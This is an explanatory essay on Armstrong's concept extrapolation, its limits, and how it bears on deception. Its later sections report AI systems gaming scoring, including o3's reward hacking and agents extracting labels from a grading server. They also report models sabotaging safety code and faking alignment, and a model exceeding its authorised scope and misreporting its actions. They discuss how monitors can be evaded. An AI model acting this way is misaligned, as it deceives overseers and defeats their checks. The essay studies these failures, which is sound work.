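Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap. He told the AXRP podcast that idealised feedback or being cautious across the candidates could replace it. He also mentioned following the most likely extension at each point, and fitting people's values to their views about what those values should be. He said nobody knew which of these would work best, and that some might fail immediately.

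Idealised feedback is the judgement people would give under conditions they consider better. Armstrong acknowledges that working this out is another extrapolation. In the diamond case, the ideal judge would know that the video was fake. To simulate this judge, an AI would already need to know what the direct translator knows. Idealising judgements could be more useful for questions of value, since people sometimes agree about what makes a judgement fair before they agree on the answer.

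Caution doesn't require anyone to identify the right candidate. Armstrong called his suggestion of adding the logarithms of the candidates' values a placeholder and not a full method, but it shows how this could work. Suppose an AI has ten units of resources, and each of two goals gains value in proportion to what it receives. The AI then chooses x to maximise

ln x + ln(10 − x).

The total is highest, at about 3.22, when each goal gets five units. Splitting them nine to one gives 2.20, and the total falls without limit as one goal's share approaches zero, so the AI will never abandon either goal completely. Making one candidate's goal a million times more important does not change the split, because it adds the same constant to every option. However, if three of four candidates are versions of the same misreading, that misreading gets 7.5 of the ten units.

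Mixing the possible answers suits some questions that human values leave open. Armstrong said that most people have no answer to how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but that most answers they might give would leave a world with both art and people. A mixture of those answers would probably be acceptable to almost everyone. Even a goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, since there can be more of both.

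Caution fails when the goals are opposed, as in the bank-balance example from Daniel Filan, AXRP's host. If a balance of x is worth x under the goal that favors a high balance and 1/x under the one that favors a low balance, the logarithms of the two values always add up to zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer any balance. If it is worth x under one and 10 − x under the other, the AI aims for five, which satisfies neither. Armstrong accepts that caution doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, such as wanting people to be happy and wanting them to suffer. The teddy bears may be such a case, because if making each bear is a kindness on one view and a wrong on another, making half as many doesn't resolve anything.

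Compromise is also the wrong approach to questions of fact, because the diamond is either in the room or not. The cautious rule is to reject any plan that at least one candidate rates as bad. This is safe if the direct translator is among the candidates, but each poor candidate makes the rule reject more good plans. If eight candidates each independently misclassify 5% of good plans as bad, the rule accepts only about 66% of the good plans.

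### The blockchain objection

In Filan's example, the goal reverses when the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. The blockchain keeps getting longer, so almost every day it reaches a length that no AI has seen before. The same trick works for any goal and with any quantity that keeps reaching new values, so opposed candidate goals are always available.

This resembles a puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date would be both green and grue. Armstrong accepted that model splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extensions is always huge. But he thought far fewer were acceptable, and that if Filan planned to change his mind, something he said or did would show some trace of it.

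Armstrong also tried to treat the blockchain as irrelevant because hardly anyone cares about it for its own sake. He argued that an AI needs to extend the values that make someone want money, and that how the bank balance serves those values is mostly a matter of fact. Filan replied that the AI still has to decide what to do about the balance when the blockchain gets longer, and asked how a programmer would tell an AI that values may depend on some things but not on the blockchain.

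Armstrong suggested scoring candidates on simplicity, on whether they reverse for no reason, and on how well they fit people's views about their own values. He didn't want to rely too much on simplicity.

Armstrong also hoped that many odd candidates would cancel out. Filan objected that the ordinary reading and its exact reverse would cancel too. If one candidate gives human life a value of 1 tomorrow and another gives it −1, the average is zero, and the AI stops caring whether people live. Armstrong answered that departures from the old value should balance around it. For example, a candidate that drops the value to 0 and one that doubles it to 2 still average 1. But this only works if the set of candidates is centred on the old value. Adding the reversed candidate to those with values of 1, 0 and 2 lowers the average to 0.5. So the AI has to give reversals less weight before averaging.

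Filan concluded that the method needs a prior, a set of weights on the candidates that doesn't come from the examples. Armstrong agreed, and noted that using people's preferences about their preferences as evidence requires assumptions about how their statements relate to what they value.

The objection shows that an AI can't be neutral between everything that fits the examples and then rely on caution to produce something sensible. It doesn't prove that value extrapolation is impossible, since it would equally rule out learning from experience. But someone has to decide which changes are relevant, and this is partly a decision about values. Filan contrasted a longer blockchain with an event that turned off everyone's consciousness. Both would be new to the AI, but only the loss of consciousness should change what it does, and people see the difference because they already know what matters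 to them. An AI that began with some information about human values could often see it too. For instance, it could infer from other things a person cares about that they would stop wanting more of a painkiller at a dangerous dose.

Candidates like Filan's can also arise in practice. D-BAT's second model might learn to reverse its answers whenever the lighting changes, with the lighting playing the role of the blockchain. A person can reject this model after seeing a few of its answers, because anyone can tell that a smiling face marked HAPPY isn't sad. When nobody can check the answers, developers have to rule out such reversals before training, and the prior they use may also exclude a reversal that people would have wanted.

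## Concepts that humans do not yet have

People could put the earlier candidates into words. They understand what it means for the diamond to be in the room, even when they can't tell whether it is. But a more capable system may do much of its reasoning with concepts that people have no words for. The goal its developers intended might then have no clear counterpart in the system's model of the world. Even if it had one, people might not recognise it among the candidates.

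The AI at the chemical plant, for example, might stop sorting compounds into toxic and harmless. It might instead track some property of whole mixtures that predicts illness much better and cuts across the old categories. Its developers asked it to keep emissions safe, so somebody has to decide which values of this property count as safe, but the developers don't understand the property.

Armstrong said on AXRP that his formal account of world-models can express even the weirdest changes of this kind. But someone can write down a translation between new features and old ones without knowing whether it is the right one.

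### Energy, air and legal equality

Some new concepts refine old ones, as relativity did with energy. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine-tenths, the relativistic figure is more than three times Newton's. The two agree almost perfectly wherever anyone had used the old concept, and Armstrong sees no serious alternative to the relativistic concept as its successor. He thinks concepts in physics are usually easy to extend in this way because the old ones turned out to approximate simple underlying laws. He also warns that physics may be a misleading guide, since scientists may have discarded other possible successors, and that energy in general relativity may be an exception.

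Armstrong said that air and fire, as the ancient Greeks used them to explain the world, have no real successor in modern science. Some predictions based on them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink. Filan objected that people still talk about air and mostly agree on what it is. Armstrong asked whether the same was true of earth, and whether the gas around another planet would count as air.

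An AI instructed to keep the four elements in balance would therefore be stuck, because it could not work out from modern physics what to balance.

Legal equality is a third kind of case, because people constructed it. Human feelings about fairness often conflict, and the way someone tells a story can make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair. People distilled some of these feelings into a fairly simple rule and left others out, so legal equality permits a good deal of inequality. Armstrong thinks that if people started again from the same feelings, they might end up with a different concept. He still counts legal equality as a successful extrapolation, reasonably close to its origins.

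He added that the concept of equal rights has been easy to apply partly because the line between humans and other animals is clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with somewhat different abilities and values, it would be harder to define. People could then draw the boundary more widely. They could also choose not to create difficult cases that don't exist yet, which would protect the concept without extending it.

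All these verdicts come from people who already have the later concept. Someone who knew only Newton's physics could check that a proposed replacement for energy agreed with the old concept in familiar cases, but every candidate passes that test. They would have to learn some of the new theory to tell a refinement from a substitute.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn such concepts, because programs have played it better than any human for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

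They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. Before it moves, the program compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains why it prefers one to another, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They looked for the simplest vector v (the one whose entries have the smallest total size) that satisfies

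v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity along the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ is its activity along one it rejects. The concept is therefore something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

This produced many concept vectors, so the researchers applied two filters. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. The earlier version studied some examples and was then tested on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then kept only the vectors that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 1.7% of the original concepts passed both filters.

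Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then attempted new ones. Nobody named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
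| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The result is still encouraging, but less certain than the paper suggests.

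It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers compared the lessons with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat it to that same square afterwards. The pawn move weakened the enemy king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

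One player who was taught another concept, which favoured space and active pieces over material and the king's safety, found the right move before the lesson but rejected the right move in a new position afterwards. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. They suspect that the grandmasters preferred familiar strategies.

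The study shows that people can probably learn some machine concepts from examples, without words for them. However, the filters made the test favourable, because the players saw only concepts that another network could learn.

Goals are also harder to check than chess moves. Winning at chess is clearly defined, and a strong program can test whether an unfamiliar plan wins, so a player can trust the bishop manoeuvre without fully understanding it. There is no comparable test for "safe" or "flourishing". If people studied an AI's examples of human flourishing until they agreed with its choices, they might have understood a better version of their own goal, or the AI might have persuaded them to adopt a different one.

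### When the teacher knows less than the student

Perhaps people don't need to learn the new concepts. They could give the AI imperfect labels and hope it works out what they meant. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and they study it by letting a small model stand in for people. The small model trains on correct answers and then labels examples for a larger one. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, the usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

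PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number.

The original experiments used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. OpenAI announced in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) that the student even solved hard problems that the teacher had failed. But the student did particularly badly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which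 is the job of a reward model and was the task closest to learning a goal.

Later work found more problems. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) treats the task as passing a hidden concept from teacher to student, and shows that plain training on weak labels taught the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. A reporter that simulates human judgement fails in much the same way. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher labelled photographs unlike those it had learned from, and the student did worse than the teacher with 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. This is the most relevant result for concept extrapolation, because people supervising a system with a new world-model would also label cases unlike any they had learned from.

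The size of the gap between teacher and student also seems to matter. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with seven billion parameters improved more with a teacher of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. This is discouraging if the student eventually far surpasses any human, although larger students also made better use of weak teachers.

The highest figure comes from a 2026 paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which again tested whether a student could predict people's preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, and their best method recovered 0.97.

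That method also worked to some extent on other tasks. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was within the margin of error.

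The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and told them how much of the gap they had recovered. Nobody would have such a server for a superhuman concept. Some agents abused the server by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even honest agents chose methods by how well they matched known answers. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that success is hard to verify when humans don't know the truth.

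All of these experiments use concepts that people already have, such as correct code or a preferred reply. They show that a strong model can sometimes recover a familiar concept from poor labels. The same method can't test whether the model would extend "safe" correctly to the chemical plant's unnamed property, because nobody could supply the ceiling to measure it against.

Wen and colleagues found some of the agents' ideas alien, but understanding and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have, which is mildly reassuring. They expect this to change if agents are trained only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce ideas that people can follow.

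### If minds share their concepts

The problem would be much easier if capable minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is associated with a similar view, the natural abstractions hypothesis. As Soares paraphrases it, concepts have a common format that is a fairly objective fact about the world. Someone who mastered that format could understand an AI's concepts and perhaps select the ones it should pursue. On this view, an AI's concept of safety might be unfamiliar in its details, but people would have a principled way to find it.

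Evidence from chess partly supports the hypothesis. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, even though AlphaZero learned without human games. But the overlap isn't complete. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. At one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human ones along 7,857. They treat this difference as a rough sign that AlphaZero uses concepts missing from human play.

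One method the Claude agents invented depends on a similar assumption. It scores each weak label largely by how well the label fits the student's own internal groupings, then trains the student on the best-scoring half of the examples. The method recovered 0.75 of the gap, which suggests that human preferences often match groups the student already has. But if people meant something that cut across those groups, the method would tend to discard the labels that showed it.

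Soares praised the aim of Wentworth's research but doubts that it will succeed. He separates the claim that facts about the world determine which concepts are useful from the claim that understanding this would let people read even an alien mind. He thinks at least the second is wrong, though he said he had yet to write up his reasons. The chess study fits his doubt fairly well, because Schut and colleagues located concepts and taught some of them but admit that their descriptions may not capture what the concepts are.

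Moral concepts may be less natural than physical ones. Any mind that studies matter closely will probably notice the structure of diamond. An AI that models human society would also need the concept of legal equality, if only to predict what courts will do. But learning how people use the concept now wouldn't settle how it should apply to a world of copied minds, because people built it out of conflicting feelings and might have built it differently.

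Concept extrapolation offers part of a method for this problem. At the chemical plant, the generation step might produce two readings of "safe" that disagree about certain mixtures. The developers could choose between the readings by looking at what each mixture does to people, much as the grandmasters learned from positions. They wouldn't need a name for the property that separates the readings. This works for refinements, as long as people can understand and judge the consequences.

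Concept extrapolation would help much less with a concept that has no successor. The methods tested so far always return classifiers that fit the old examples, and they have no way to indicate that none of these classifiers should keep the old name. Given enough labelled examples of "balanced elements", they would produce several candidates, and a person might pick the least strange. They also wouldn't settle a case like legal equality, where several extensions could be acceptable and people have to decide which one to build. Armstrong's framework describes both situations clearly, but it doesn't yet include a way for an AI to tell which one it is in.

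## Deception, and systems that know what is wanted but pursue something else

The developers of the chemical plant's AI couldn't say which of its newly discovered mixtures were safe. Suppose they settle the question, and the AI can apply their answer to any mixture. It might still run the plant for maximum output and tell the inspectors whatever keeps them satisfied. The developers and the AI both already know what "safe" means, so it is hard to see what extrapolating the concept further would add.

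### The reward and the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses actions, a reward function scores the results, and the training process adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The policy itself doesn't have to contain or use the reward function, and developers usually run the finished policy without one. A correct reward therefore affects what the policy pursues only through the situations that came up in training.

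*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and lost points throughout, even though it could observe its rewards and so had evidence that it was doing the wrong thing.

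In another of their examples, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy monsters. The agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were worth having. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples.

The monster game differs from CoinRun, where the training rewards fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the right". In the monster game, the agent got points for apples and none for shields, so the rewards already distinguished the two. A step that generated alternative interpretations of the reward might have found no ambiguity. The problem was that a policy that favored shields too strongly also did well in short games.

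The 2022 survey *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, makes this gap its main objection to Armstrong's work. Larsen, who wrote most of the survey, liked that the approach tackles distributional shift, the change between the situations a system trained on and the ones it meets later. He considered this one of the fundamental hard parts of alignment. But he thought developers could work out the correct extrapolation and still be unable to train a deep-learning system to pursue it, because training rewards behaviour and nobody knew how to use that to give a system particular values.

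Larsen thought the approach might work well in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system can predict the results of several plans and use an explicit reward function to choose among them. Replacing the reward function in such a system changes its choices at once. The planner will also search for outcomes that the reward function overrates, but concept extrapolation is meant to reduce those errors. So the force of Larsen's objection depends on how people build advanced AI. He had in mind systems trained end to end, with no separate component for the goal. The survey also warns that many of its opinions could easily change.

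Larsen doubted that rewards reliably produce a system that is trying to achieve what the reward measures. The CoinRun result doesn't settle this, because he wouldn't deny that rewards change behaviour.

### Misreading a goal and not caring about it

A system may do the wrong thing because it misread the goal, or because it understood the goal and pursued another. Better extrapolation is a natural remedy for misreading, but it gives no new information to a system that fully understood the goal.

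For simple agents, the question may have no answer. Shah and colleagues say that an agent has misgeneralised its goal if it could easily learn to do the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal. They don't require the agent to represent any goal internally. The agent that collects shields has probably never formed an idea of what its designers wanted, so it can't have disregarded one.

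Language models can describe what people want, so the question makes more sense for them, but it can still be hard to answer. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten example conversations in which the model requests the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the instructions told Gopher to give the answer once it had all the values. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher responded, "What's 6?", and gave the correct total after the user answered "6". It could plainly do the arithmetic, but it seems to have learned from the examples that it must request something first. It appears to have misread the task despite having all the knowledge it needed.

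Later models provide better evidence that a system can know what is wanted but pursue something else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models exploited flaws in the scoring of its tests instead of doing the tasks. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because o3 could see the full scoring code in the research problems. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user intended, and it answered no each time.

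A smaller test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, compared o3 with four other models in scenarios partly adapted from METR's. Again, o3 exploited the scoring most, often after being told not to. Another language model judged the results, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

These findings count against the simplest version of Armstrong's case, in which a system behaves badly because it no longer understands what people mean. But a correct answer to a question doesn't show that the model was using that knowledge when it acted. People can also say what they should have done, sometimes without having thought about it beforehand. And if o3's training sometimes gave high scores for exploiting a flaw, the reward was wrong. "Solve the problem" and "get a high score" would then be two candidate goals that both fit honest solutions, and training would have favoured the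 wrong one. Developers could use concept extrapolation to find such cases and correct the reward. They would be correcting their own training process, though, since the model could already say what users wanted.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, attributes the decision to internal tests, which found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

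Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway. Its stated reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

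Both reasons partly resemble misreadings of the instructions. A person who thinks a rule exists only to prevent harm might set it aside when they expect none, and might treat anything the rule doesn't mention as allowed. In some of the tests, however, the instructions said that everything not listed was out of scope, so the second reason is hard to explain as a misreading. The first is harder to assess because the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation, where its actions really would have been harmless. The institute, which ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, raised that possibility itself but still counted the behaviour as a failure to follow instructions.

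So both explanations can apply to a single decision. A system may know that an action breaks a rule, give the rule some weight, and still accept a poor argument for an exception because the exception helps it finish the task. Better extrapolation might rule out that argument, but the system would still aim to finish the task and might find another.

### How cheating can spread

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examined whether exploiting a scoring flaw, a fairly narrow fault, leads to worse faults. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit scoring, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew could be exploited.

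The model learned to exploit them, as the researchers expected. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned about half the time.

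The researchers chose exploitable tasks and told the model about exploits, so these percentages don't indicate how often ordinary training has this effect. But the results show that rewarding a system for something narrow can teach it a much broader tendency to mislead people.

The attempt to repair the model is even more relevant to concept extrapolation. The researchers gave it standard safety training, which uses people's preferences to shape its replies in conversation. It then behaved well in conversation-like tests but remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent. Anyone judging it by its answers to questions would have thought the training had worked.

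A selection step that relies on such answers has the same weakness. Suppose a system misreads the goal in 1% of cases. It has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 random tests without an error, so testing will probably expose the fault. But a system that understands the goal without sharing it, and gives the intended answer whenever people are checking, will pass all 500 tests. So will a system that shares the goal. If the developers thought these two systems equally likely before the tests, they have no reason to change their minds afterwards, and more labels of the same kind won't help them tell which one they have.

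The difficulty is greater in what Evan Hubinger calls deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in order to protect a different goal. This deception requires an accurate understanding of what the trainers want, because without it the system would make mistakes and training would correct them.

### Goals that outlast their training

If a system's goal can persist through training that rewards something else, developers have to consider when to supply the right objective as well as what it is. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes, where an agent was rewarded for reaching an object with a particular shape and colour.

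Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve possible goals, made from three colours and four shapes. They then gave copies of each agent a second round of training on one of eight goals, which produced 96 more agents. They also trained 190 agents with an unrewarded decoy in the maze during at least some of the training. To test the agents' preferences, they put each one in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair and agent.

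The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score every object for each agent. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents most strongly preferred crosses.

They also still preferred features that only the first round had rewarded. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first round also interfered with the second. If an agent had first trained on a red object of another shape, later training on red crosses mostly strengthened its preference for red, and its preference for crosses ended up much weaker than that of an agent trained only on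 red crosses.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. A list φ records which features an object has, and a small set of numbers w represents what the agent values. A matrix S describes how easily the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The object's value is v = φ · Sw. Training on that object raises its value to a level 1/τ and then stops, which changes w to approximately

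w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The important point is that training changes w only as much as it needs to. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the agent confuses none of them, every value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal object is worth 1. The agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses:

| | After red diamonds | After red crosses as well | Red crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
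| Value of red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Value of diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Value of cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross in total | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond in total | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

When the second round begins, the agent already values a red cross at 0.50 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.50, split evenly between red and cross. The agent now values red crosses as much as an agent trained only on red crosses, and it would do just as well in a maze with only a red cross. The second reward was correct and training on it succeeded, but the agent values a red diamond, its old goal, even more and would still tend to choose it if both were available.

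The full model, which Brown and Young fitted to all the agents, predicted the preferred object in about 88% of cases. A version that left out everything before the last round was right in only 77%. A version that included both rounds but not their order reached 87%, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall.

Brown and Young tested only one type of network and one training method, gave each agent at most two rounds of training, and trained only one agent for each sequence. None of the agents could deceive anybody. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an extrapolated objective will replace whatever a system learned before. They also suggest that including red diamonds as unrewarded decoys in the second round would partly remedy the problem, because training would then tend to lower the value the agent places on them. A generation step could help developers notice that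 they need those decoys, provided it looked for differences between policies as well as between readings of the reward.

### Deception that begins as a misreading

These results also support a good defence of concept extrapolation. Suppose that early in training, doing the task properly always earns a high score, and the system comes to pursue the score instead of the task. It isn't yet deceiving anyone, because it has only settled on the wrong one of two goals that fit its experience. Later it becomes capable enough to recognise that people would correct it if they knew its goal, which gives it a reason to mislead them. If the developers had separated the two goals at the start, the system might never have acquired one that it needed to hide.

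Armstrong described his system that writes HAPPY across miserable faces to AXRP as a toy model of wireheading. It fits this account because its goal was ambiguous before it had any way to wirehead.

The monster game shows that early intervention can work. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent on games of 100 steps, it encountered periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. This required no change to the reward, only training that included situations in which seeking shields and pursuing the intended goal led to different behaviour.

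Anthropic's study offers more direct support, because misalignment there depended on what the cheating appeared to mean. The researchers repeated the training but added a line to the instructions presenting exploitation of the scoring as acceptable. The model still learned to exploit the scoring in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. More varied safety training also helped, as did preventing the cheating.

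*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* takes this kind of result as a sign that models infer something about their role from how training presents a behaviour. On this view, a model rewarded for forbidden shortcuts learns to act like a system that breaks rules, including on unrelated tasks. A model that takes the same shortcuts with permission doesn't learn this. If so, the spread of bad behaviour is a case of extending a concept too far from limited examples. This is probably the best evidence that some deception begins as an extrapolation problem. However, the remedy didn't involve generating candidates, and the researchers had to know about the cheating before they could write the added line.

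Another advantage of concept extrapolation against deception is that it doesn't depend on what the system says about itself, so a system couldn't remove a candidate from the list by lying about its goal. For example, the classifiers that ACE trained on Roger and colleagues' tests could pick out tampered measurements without asking any model whether it had tampered. Daniels and colleagues contrast their way of training candidates with attempts to understand a network's internal workings, which they consider far from able to predict its behaviour in new situations.

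The list shows which goals fit the training data, but developers also need to know which one the system has. If the candidates are "solve the problem" and "get a high score", developers learn that the second is possible and can improve the training data for the next system, but they can't tell from the list whether the present one is pursuing the score.

Using one of the classifiers to monitor the system could be a real gain, but training the system to satisfy it would require care. Larsen raised a similar concern about the Alignment Research Center's reporters, which are meant to reveal what another model knows. Optimising against a reporter pushes the system towards cases where the reporter is wrong. A classifier that identifies tampering very well in a fixed set of texts may do much worse once another system earns rewards for getting past it.

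The method also needs unlabelled examples on which the candidates disagree, and these may not exist early enough. In another game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilled, it clears nearly all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. In a version where trees can't grow back after the last one has gone, it never recovers. While the agent is still clumsy, it encounters hardly any situations in which "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" call for different actions. To provide such examples, the developers would have to anticipate the scarcity and build it into the training.

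A system that is already deceptive makes this problem harder. If it behaves well while people collect examples, it adds none of the behaviour they need to see. In the tampering tests, ACE needed fakes among the untrusted cases to separate its two classifiers. Without them, the classifiers would have had nothing relevant to disagree about.

A deceptive system does not have to start from a misreading of what people want. *Truth and advantage*, a response to a draft essay on AI safety, points out that misleading the operators can help with many different objectives, and that this is a fact about the world more than about any particular AI. It lists three ways to keep an AI from being deceptive: making the fact false, stopping the AI from noticing it, or stopping the AI from taking advantage of it. The response equates the first with solving alignment in its full, difficult sense. It objects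 to the second because truths are connected, so an AI that is good at reasoning will tend to work out what people hide from it.

Concept extrapolation helps mainly by preventing systems from misreading what developers want. Each misreading prevented removes one goal that deception would have served. But a system can pick up an unwanted goal in other ways, as Brown and Young's agents did when they kept an old preference through training with a correct reward. If such a system became capable enough, misleading people could help it protect that goal, even if it accurately understood what developers wanted. To prevent this, developers would have to control what the policy pursues, and better candidate interpretations of what they want don't give them that control.

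## Where the research would matter most

A method can be useful even if it doesn't control what a superintelligence pursues. Aligned AI planned to sell companies methods for making their existing AI cautious in unfamiliar situations, spread these methods widely, and upgrade them before more capable systems arrived. Armstrong expected superintelligence to follow soon after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might leave no time to persuade developers to add alignment once AGI existed.

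Gorman traced the plan to her habit of asking Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AIs people were building. When he answered that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" In Armstrong's 2022 Q&A, the company compared its future product to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers. Engineers would want such software even without regulation, because they don't want their bridges to fall down. AI companies similarly want to avoid bad publicity and legal settlements.

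### Whether narrow systems are a useful model

Bensinger objected to both the research and the plan to spread it. He saw little overlap between making an image classifier more conservative and making an AGI safe, and compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. An uncertain classifier can decline to give a label, but an agent halfway through a complicated task may have no equally safe option, because stopping also has consequences.

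He also worried that if people started calling image classifiers and Go programs "aligned", the field might wrongly think it was solving the original problem. He wanted to keep the word for AGI, where he expected most of the difficulty to come from new kinds of risk.

Gorman agreed that aligning an AGI isn't just a larger version of making narrow systems robust, but she wanted a version of the problem that researchers could study immediately. Armstrong told AXRP that people misunderstood the direction of the work. His team had started with a plan for advanced AI and was applying it to the simplest non-trivial problem they could find, rather than expecting to build up from image classification to alignment.

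Filan, AXRP's host, pointed out that an AGI might still need changes that no image classifier would reveal. Armstrong answered that his team could experiment freely with classifiers because they weren't dangerous. He would use a method on an AGI only if the work had produced a theory solid enough to justify it, not just because it had worked on images. He noted that imaginary cases, such as a person on a falling cannonball, had helped physicists develop relativity.

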